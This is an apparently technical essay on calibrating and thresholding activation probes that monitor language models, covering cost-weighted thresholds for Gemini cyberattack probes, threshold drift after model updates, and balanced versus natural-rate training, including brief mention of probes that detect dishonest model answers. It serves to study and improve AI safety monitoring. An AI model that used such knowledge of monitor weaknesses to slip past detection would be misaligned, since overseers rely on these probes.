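In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind choose a threshold from error rates without fixing a budget. Their probes look for requests for help with cyberattacks. They pick the threshold with the lowest weighted error, giving a weight of 50 to false positives on ordinary prompts, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false positives on hard negatives, which are harmless questions about security. Their reasons are that they almost never want to flag an ordinary prompt and that attacks are rare. (The paper says "true negatives are very rare", presumably a slip.)

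The validation data that determine the threshold consist of one set of ordinary prompts and one set of attacks. They contain no hard negatives, so the weight of 2 has no influence, and the threshold minimises

50 × FPR + 5 × (1 − TPR)

If the threshold is lowered slightly, the probe also flags the prompts that score just below it. This reduces the total only if the true-positive rate rises more than ten times as much as the false-positive rate, so those scores must be more than ten times as common among attacks as among ordinary prompts. The probe therefore flags a prompt when its score has a likelihood ratio above 10.

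That number can be turned into costs. With F for the cost of a false alarm, M for the cost of a miss and r for the class rate, the cheapest cut-off on the likelihood ratio is (F/M) × (1 − r)/r. Setting this equal to 10 gives

M/F = (1 − r)/(10r)

| Share of requests that are attacks | Implied cost of a miss, in false alarms | Probability of attack for a request at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 9.1% | 1 | 50% |
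| 1% | 9.9 | 9.2% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 1.0% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 0.1% |

If one request in 1,000 is an attack, weights of 50 on the false-alarm rate and 5 on the miss rate treat a missed attack as about 100 times as bad as a false alarm. The same weights would strongly favor missing attacks over bothering ordinary users if attacks made up half of all traffic.

Kramár and colleagues had first given misses a weight of 1, which amounts to requiring a likelihood ratio of 50. They changed it because the probes missed too many attacks. The test results for the design they selected show the difference:

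| | Likelihood ratio of 10 | Likelihood ratio of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.21% |
| Short hard negatives flagged | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 16.7% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 26% | 39% |
| Attacks disguised as stories missed | 42% | 70% |

Lowering the weight from 50 to 10 flags another 0.49% of ordinary prompts and another 8.1% of short attacks. Scores between the two thresholds are therefore about 17 times as common among short attacks as among ordinary prompts, which is between 10 and 50, as expected. The agreement is only approximate because the test prompts differ from the validation prompts and the weights also influence which of 100 training runs the researchers keep. If one request in 1,000 were a short attack, the change would catch 81 more attacks per million requests and add about 4,900 false alarms, or about 60 for each additional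 attack caught.

In the running example, a likelihood ratio of 10 gives a false-positive rate of 1.2%, so the weighted rule is close to a 1% budget. The two would differ more with a worse probe. If the probe were so poor that no score was ten times as common among attacks as among negatives, the weighted rule would flag nothing, while a 1% budget would still produce false alarms on 1% of negatives, whether or not it caught any attacks. However, the weighted rule needs examples of attacks, and its threshold is right only if real attacks score like the ones in the validation set.

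### When the model underneath changes

Updating the language model can make a threshold inaccurate even when the traffic stays the same, because the new version produces different activations. Shire and Kim trained probes on equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts and set thresholds for a 1% false-positive rate. They then updated the language model but kept the probe and threshold. In the worst case, replacing the base version of Mistral-7B with its instruction-tuned version raised the false-positive rate from 1.0% to 15.1%, although AUROC fell by less than 0.006.

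Shire and Kim reset the threshold by running 1,000 benign prompts through the new model and using the scores to set a new 1% cut-off. Across nine combinations of update and dataset, the average false-positive rate was then close to the target, at 0.96 to 1.02 times its value. Ben-Ami and colleagues corrected a similar shift in scores by refitting the intercept on eight labelled videos, but resetting the threshold needs only negatives, and these can be stored examples if they still resemble the traffic.

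These figures are averages over many random splits of the data, and resetting the threshold once is less exact. With 1,000 negatives, the false-positive rate has a standard deviation of 0.31 percentage points, almost a third of the 1% target. Setting the threshold at the fifth-highest score among those negatives would give 95% confidence that the rate stays at or below 1%, with an average rate of 0.5%.

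An operator without stored prompts might set the new threshold so that the probe flags the same share of live traffic after the update as before. When 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update, this gave a false-positive rate of 0.98 to 1.09 times the target. When the harmful share rose from 1% to 5%, the false-positive rate fell to 0.12 to 0.31 times the target, and the probes caught only 21% to 23% of harmful prompts on one dataset and 31% to 32% on the other.

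The arithmetic shows why. On the first dataset, the probes had caught about 40% of harmful prompts before the update, so they flagged

1% × 0.40 + 99% × 0.01 = 1.39%

of all traffic. If the threshold must still flag 1.39% when 5% of prompts are harmful, the probe can't catch more than 1.39/5, or 28%, of them, even if every flag is correct. Matching the flagged share therefore makes the monitor less sensitive exactly when attacks become more common.

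### Why restandardising on live traffic fails

Shire and Kim also tried keeping the threshold fixed and adjusting the probes' inputs. Like many probes, theirs standardise each activation by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both measured on the training data. After the model is updated, it seems natural to measure both again on the data the new model processes.

In the new measurements, the false-positive rate was 1.01 to 1.71 times the target on the probes' own balanced training prompts. On traffic with 1% harmful prompts, it was 4.7 to 9.8 times the target on one dataset and 22 to 24 times on the other. In eight of the nine combinations, that was worse than doing nothing.

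The class rate explains most of this. Let m₁ and m₀ be the average activations of positives and negatives in the new model. In balanced data, the overall mean is halfway between them:

balanced mean = ½ m₁ + ½ m₀

In traffic with class rate r, it is

traffic mean = r m₁ + (1 − r) m₀

The traffic mean is closer to the negatives. Subtracting it instead of the balanced mean leaves every standardised activation shifted towards the positives. Because the score is a weighted sum of those activations, every score rises by

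(½ − r) × (average score of positives − average score of negatives)

if the standard deviations stay the same. At a class rate of 1%, this is 0.49 times the distance between the class means, so the average negative now scores almost what the midpoint between the classes used to score. The probe still has the intercept and threshold that suited the old scale.

In the running example, the class means are 9 apart, and every score rises by 4.41. The average negative moves from −4.5 to −0.09, so its reported probability rises from 1% to 48%. A threshold that had a 1% false-positive rate now has a 20% rate.

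The study provides a check on the same calculation. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, AUROC determines the distance between the class means in standard deviations. After the updates, the AUROCs on the first dataset were 0.911 to 0.921, so the predicted false-positive rate is 8 to 9 times the target. On the second dataset they were 0.967 and 0.974, so the predicted rate is 15 to 16 times the target. The predictions fall within the observed range for the first dataset and somewhat below it for the second.

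The standard deviations probably account for some of the shortfall. In balanced data, the distance between the classes adds to the spread of each activation. Traffic that is nearly all negative lacks this extra spread, so its standard deviations are smaller, and dividing by them stretches the scores. Benign prompts alone are no better as a reference for re-centring a balanced probe, because with r at zero, re-centring raises the scores by half the distance between the classes. They are still the right data for resetting a threshold.

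### What a false-alarm budget leaves unknown

With a budget, an operator knows roughly how much work to expect. If positives are rare, a false-positive rate of 1% means about 10,000 false alarms per million cases. But the operator can't predict from the budget alone what share of the alarms will be real, because that depends on how common positives are. In the running example, precision at this threshold is 43% if 1% of cases are positive, 7% if 0.1% are, and 0.7% if 0.01% are.

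The share of traffic flagged gives some information about precision, the fraction of flags that are real. If the probe flags 1.74% of cases and at most 1% of all cases are false alarms, at least about 43% of the flags must be real. At lower class rates, a small error in the estimated false-positive rate can exceed the entire share of cases that are true alarms, so labelling 100 flagged cases is a more dependable way to measure precision.

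The flagged share alone isn't enough to determine how many positives the probe misses. Subtracting the false alarms from it leaves the class rate multiplied by the true-positive rate. If the result is 0.75%, the probe may be catching three quarters of a 1% class or a quarter of a 3% class.

Meeting the budget also doesn't show that the probe detects anything. A probe that outputs random numbers would meet a 5% budget, and it would catch 5% of positives. The share of positives caught at a given false-alarm rate depends heavily on the signal. When Schirmer and colleagues monitored a language model's solutions to maths problems at a false-alarm rate of about 30%, scores from a model trained to grade reasoning steps caught over 90% of wrong solutions, while the solving model's own word probabilities caught around half.

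Measuring the detection rate requires positives that resemble the ones in deployment, and the ones the probe missed are hard to find. In the running example at a 1% class rate, only about one unflagged case in 390 is positive, so an operator sampling unflagged traffic at random would have to label about 4,000 cases to find ten missed positives.

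## Should a probe be trained on balanced data at all?

A probe trained at the deployment rate needs no offset, so balancing is worth the extra step only if it makes the probe better at ranking positives above negatives. Medical statisticians have tested balancing on models that predict disease or death from at most a few dozen measurements. They agree that it makes the probabilities worse. Its effect on ranking depends on the kind of model, and they found no gain for logistic regression, which is the usual probe.

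### The case against balancing

Much of the criticism goes back to a simulation by van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*. They generated datasets of 2,500 or 5,000 cases with 3 to 24 predictors, in which 30%, 10% or 1% of cases were positive, and repeated each of the 24 combinations 2,000 times. They fitted logistic regressions to the original data and to three versions balanced by discarding negatives, duplicating positives, or adding synthetic positives with SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique). SMOTE places each new positive at a random point on the line between a real positive and one of its nearest positive neighbours.

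Models trained on the original data never had a lower median AUROC than models trained on the balanced versions. Discarding negatives often reduced the AUROC, especially at a 1% positive rate, where 2,500 cases contain only about 25 positives and balancing leaves 50 cases. After balancing, the probabilities were far too high. Correcting them on average would have required adding −4.5 or less to the logits at a 1% rate (which has a logit of −4.60), −2.1 or less at 10% (−2.20) and −0.7 or less at 30% (−0.85). When van den Goorbergh and colleagues refitted the intercept on the original data, the remaining error was close to zero, except in one scenario where the balanced fit failed.

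They also found that moving the threshold has the same benefit as balancing. In data on 3,369 women with ovarian tumours, 20% of which were malignant, the original model caught only about 30% of the malignant tumours at a threshold of 0.5. Balancing raised this to between 69% and 75%. Lowering the threshold to 0.19, the class rate, had a similar effect and left the probabilities unchanged.

*The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2024) extended the simulation to six learning algorithms, with 8 or 16 predictors. Models trained without balancing were always at least as well calibrated as those trained with it. The effect on ranking varied. At a 2% class rate, balancing improved the AUROC of support vector machines and, to a lesser extent, random forests, but reduced it for XGBoost, a form of boosted trees. Discarding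 negatives lowered the AUROC of logistic regression, while other balancing methods hardly changed it.

Carriero and colleagues warn that recalibration could not always undo the damage from balancing the data. However, they fitted only an intercept, which cannot correct a slope that is too steep or too shallow. Platt scaling on the logit fits both an intercept and a slope.

In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) tested balancing by retraining models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. Balancing lowered the AUROC by a median of 0.002 to 0.01, depending on the method. It raised the Brier score, the mean squared error of the probabilities, by 0.029 to 0.080. Ranking clearly improved only for a random forest that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care. Discarding negatives raised its AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91 but lowered the area under its precision-recall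 curve from 0.22 to 0.19.

Their logistic regressions are also a good test of the logit shift. The table compares the logit of each class rate with the correction that the balanced models needed:

| Predicted condition | Class rate | Logit of the rate | Negatives discarded | Positives duplicated | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 34.9% | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.61 | −0.67 |
| Elevated ketones | 21.6% | −1.29 | −1.38 | −1.32 | −1.27 |
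| Coronary artery disease | 11.1% | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |

The formula is accurate to within 0.1 for all three methods. Another logistic regression, which predicts cardiovascular death, needed a correction of −3.30 even on the original data. Its training procedure probably already weighted the classes, so it can't be used as an unbalanced comparison.

Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues, in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, tested a correction of this kind on simulated data and a stroke trial. The corrected models were generally better calibrated than the uncorrected balanced models and had the same AUROC. Balancing therefore does little lasting harm to a logistic regression if someone applies the offset and enough data remain. The stronger objection is that balancing and then correcting adds work without improving the ranking.

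### Why balancing can look better than it is

The results on ranking are less uniform outside logistic regression. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* tested random forests and gradient boosting on five public datasets, with 1.9 to 70 negatives per positive. These are the averages:

| Training data | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.052 | 0.850 |
| Class weights | 0.058 | 0.861 |
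| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.867 |
| Positives duplicated | 0.064 | 0.863 |
| Negatives discarded | 0.186 | 0.839 |

Here every method that kept all the data improved the ranking slightly, whereas Andersen and colleagues found small losses with different datasets and learners.

The study's advice to balance with class weights when probabilities matter doesn't carry over to probes. In logistic regression, weighting the loss raises the logits by as much as discarding negatives does. The random forests in this study grew each tree until its leaves were pure, and a leaf that contains only negatives gives a probability of zero whatever their weight. That is probably why weights and duplicates had so little effect on calibration.

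The worst result was on a dataset with 34 positives, or 1.4% of cases. Discarding negatives left about 50 training cases and raised the calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395. The study attributes this to the small training set, because another balanced sample of the same size gave an error of 0.397. But drawing a balanced sample of that size is the same as discarding negatives, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from the effect of balance. Size and balance probably both contributed. A model trained on 50 balanced cases may barely distinguish the classes, and it then outputs about 0.5 for nearly every case, although only 1.4% are positive.

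The choice of measure also affects how useful balancing appears. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* compares SMOTE with no resampling on 106 datasets, using six learners on each, for a total of 636 comparisons. SMOTE scored higher in 83.5% of them on G-mean, the square root of the true-positive rate times the true-negative rate. It scored higher in 49.7% on AUROC and 34.3% on the area under the precision-recall curve, and it made the Brier score worse in 73.9%.

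Changing the threshold alone can change G-mean a lot. For the idealised probe in the running example, which has an AUROC of 0.983, G-mean is 0.93 with a threshold of 0.5 on the reported probability and 0.70 with a threshold of 0.99. A classifier trained on rare positives and thresholded at 0.5 behaves like the probe at 0.99. Balancing its training data makes it behave like the probe at 0.5, but doesn't improve its ranking. In the benchmark, tuning the threshold without resampling beat SMOTE on G-mean by about 0.04 for both random forests and gradient boosting. Researchers who look only at G-mean won't notice the damage balancing does to the probabilities, and none of the 71 empirical studies in the review reported calibration.

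### Synthetic positives and the offset

The correction for the class rate assumes that the distribution within the positive class is fixed, but SMOTE changes that distribution, unlike discarding negatives at random. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* tested the correction on gradient boosting trained with SMOTE and found no significant change in calibration error, which went from 0.090 to 0.096. Isotonic regression, fitted to held-out data, reduced the error to 0.026. The study did not test the correction on data with discarded negatives, and relied instead on the earlier derivation by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues for that case.

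SMOTE can reduce the variance of the positive class. Each synthetic positive is (1 − λ) times one real positive plus λ times another, with λ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If the two real positives were independent, the synthetic one would have ((1 − λ)² + λ²) times the variance of a real positive, or two thirds on average. With few features, the variance shrinks less because nearest neighbours are close together. In high dimensions, even nearest neighbours are far apart. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* cites earlier work showing that SMOTE then leaves the class means unchanged but reduces the variability. Positives that are too tightly clustered make the classes look easier to separate, so the fitted logits tend to be too large.

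But this can't fully explain why the correction failed. On an income dataset, SMOTE had barely affected calibration, raising the two learners' average error from 0.022 to 0.024. There was almost no shift to undo, and subtracting the full offset raised gradient boosting's error from 0.035 to 0.082. Tree ensembles may not take on the balanced class rate the way logistic regression does. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* describes the change within the positive class as a hypothesis.

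For logistic regression, the offset was about right after SMOTE in all three clinical datasets above. The slopes were a bigger problem, at 0.74 to 0.90 where 1 is ideal, but discarding negatives gave almost the same slopes. In the simulations by van den Goorbergh and colleagues, SMOTE made the logits too extreme, more so with rarer positives and more predictors. Relying on the offset alone would therefore be unwise for a probe with thousands of activations as predictors. Fitting a slope and offset to real held-out cases corrects both errors.

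### Few positives, many negatives

All these studies of balancing used tabular data, where each case is a row of measurements such as age and blood pressure. The simulations had at most 24 predictors, while a probe often has thousands of weights and fewer training cases than that. The effect of balancing on probabilities follows from Bayes' rule and should carry over to probes, but the finding that balancing doesn't improve ranking might not.

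To test ranking directly on probes, Tyagi and Heimersheim trained spam probes on Gemma-2-9B and honesty probes on Llama-3.3-70B, using only examples where the model appeared to know the right answer. For each number of positives, they compared a balanced training set with one that had many more negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty). The larger spam set with 10 positives was 0.57% positive. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), an earlier comparison of probe types, went no lower than 5%.

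The table shows how the larger negative set changed the average performance of the five best probes. The true-positive rate is measured at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Test data | Positives in training | Change in AUROC | Change in true-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Dishonest answers | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
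| Dishonest answers | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Spam text messages | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Spam text messages | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

With up to 10 positives, the extra negatives raised AUROC by about 0.05 on the kind of data the probes had trained on. With 50 or more, the gain in AUROC almost disappeared, though the honesty probes still caught more positives. The last two rows show probes trained on emails and tested on text messages. The extra negatives mostly hurt performance in this test, perhaps because the probes learned more about ordinary emails than about ordinary messages in general.

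The arithmetic of a difference-in-means probe gives a plausible reason for the pattern. Its direction is the positives' average minus the negatives' average, so with n₁ positives and n₀ negatives the sampling noise has a variance proportional to

1/n₁ + 1/n₀

With 10 positives and 10 negatives, this is 0.2. With 1,750 negatives instead of 10, it is 0.101, so the extra negatives roughly halve the noise. Adding more can't reduce it much further, because almost all of the rest comes from the positives.

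Suppose the activations have 100 independent directions with equal noise, and the classes differ along only one of them, by three standard deviations. With 10 positives, increasing the negatives from 10 to 1,750 raises AUROC from about 0.88 to 0.93. With 100 positives, increasing the negatives from 100 to 1,750 raises it only from 0.973 to 0.978, because the probe's estimate of the direction is already accurate. The number of directions is arbitrary, but the gains are close to the ones Tyagi and Heimersheim measured.

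They gave both classes equal total weight in the loss when training their linear probes and their probes on features from a sparse autoencoder (a network that re-expresses activations as a large set of mostly inactive features), so their result doesn't support training at the natural class rate. The extra negatives improved the direction, but the fitted intercept still corresponded to a positive rate of 50%. Without the weights, the intercept from a fit to 10 positives and 1,750 negatives would correspond to a rate of 0.57%, which lowers the correct logits by 5.16.

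The test set was balanced too. This doesn't bias AUROC or the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate. Tyagi and Heimersheim show that a probe can benefit from abundant negatives, but they did not measure calibration at a realistic class rate, so we don't know how reliable its probabilities would be in use.

*TWGuard* (2026) provides some evidence for training at the natural rate. It describes a language model that screens messages from Taiwan for unsafe content. The model had higher precision at most levels of recall when trained at the natural unsafe rate of 7.2% than when trained on balanced data. Because the comparison is at equal recall, a different threshold can't explain the gap. However, the balanced version may have seen fewer or less varied safe messages, and a guard model is only a rough guide to probes.

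### When balancing makes sense

Balancing is efficient when the expense of labeling cases or running the network limits the total number of cases. Suppose a researcher can afford 1,000 cases and can find positives as easily as negatives. With 500 of each, the noise term above is 0.004. A random sample with a 1% positive rate would have 10 positives and 990 negatives, and the noise term would be 0.101, about 25 times as large.

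If the number of positives is fixed instead, adding negatives helps, but the returns diminish quickly. With k negatives per positive, the noise is proportional to 1 + 1/k. This factor falls from 2 with equal numbers to 1.25 with four negatives per positive and 1.1 with ten, and it never goes below 1. Four negatives per positive therefore give three quarters of the possible improvement. A researcher with 5,000 positives has little reason to collect millions of negatives to improve the direction, although rare kinds of negative may still be worth adding.

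Researchers also balance data to stop a probe from using topic or length as a shortcut. This requires the same ratio of positives to negatives in every topic or length group, but the ratio needn't be one to one. Using four negatives per positive on every topic makes topic just as uninformative about the label, and keeps more data. With either ratio, each group may need its own offset.

Getting a simple 50% baseline for accuracy is a weaker reason to balance the training data, because it requires only a balanced test set. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) cut both its training and test data to equal class sizes to get this baseline.

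### Four separate choices

Balancing combines four decisions that people often treat as one: which examples to collect, how to weight them in the loss, which offset to add afterwards, and where to put the threshold. The choice of examples affects the probe's direction most. The weights can also affect the direction, and they change the class rate built into the fit. The offset and threshold don't change how a two-class probe ranks examples, unless the offset differs between groups.

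These are the main combinations, with the offset that each needs at a 1% deployment rate:

| Training data | Loss weights | Rate built into the fit | Offset | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 positives, 500 random negatives | None | 50% | −4.60 | A limited budget for labels or computation |
| 500 positives, 500 negatives matched by topic | None | 50% within each topic | One per topic | Properties that a probe could guess from topic |
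| 10 positives, 1,750 random negatives | Balanced | 50% | −4.60 | Very few known positives |
| 10 positives, 1,750 random negatives | None | 0.57% | +0.57 | Very few known positives |
| Random traffic, 1% positive | None | 1% | 0 | Plenty of labelled traffic |
| Real and synthetic positives, equal numbers of negatives | None | 50%, with altered positives | Fitted with a slope on real cases | Too few or too uniform real positives |

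These offsets work only if the probe is calibrated, so a probe with more weights than training cases usually needs a slope and offset fitted on held-out data first. Once the probabilities are right, the same cost-based threshold applies in every row.

The two rows with 10 positives should rank cases about equally well if the penalty is light. A probe with more weights than training cases can separate the classes perfectly, and logistic regression then favours the direction with the widest margin, almost regardless of the class weights. The weighted version is convenient because its default offset doesn't depend on how many negatives the researcher collected. But a researcher with only 10 positives has none to spare for calibration, and Tyagi and Heimersheim held none back even for tuning their main probes. It is then safer to set the threshold from a false-alarm budget. The researcher could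 keep 300 of the 1,750 negatives out of training, which is enough for a 1% budget with 95% confidence and would raise the noise term only from 0.1006 to 0.1007.

A moderate number of synthetic positives can help when real ones are scarce. Tyagi and Heimersheim had a language model write new spam emails based on 1 to 10 real ones. Doubling the number of positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate by 0.104, about as much as doubling the real positives would have. At 10 or 20 times the original number, performance got worse, and they suspect the probes had begun to learn the language model's writing style.
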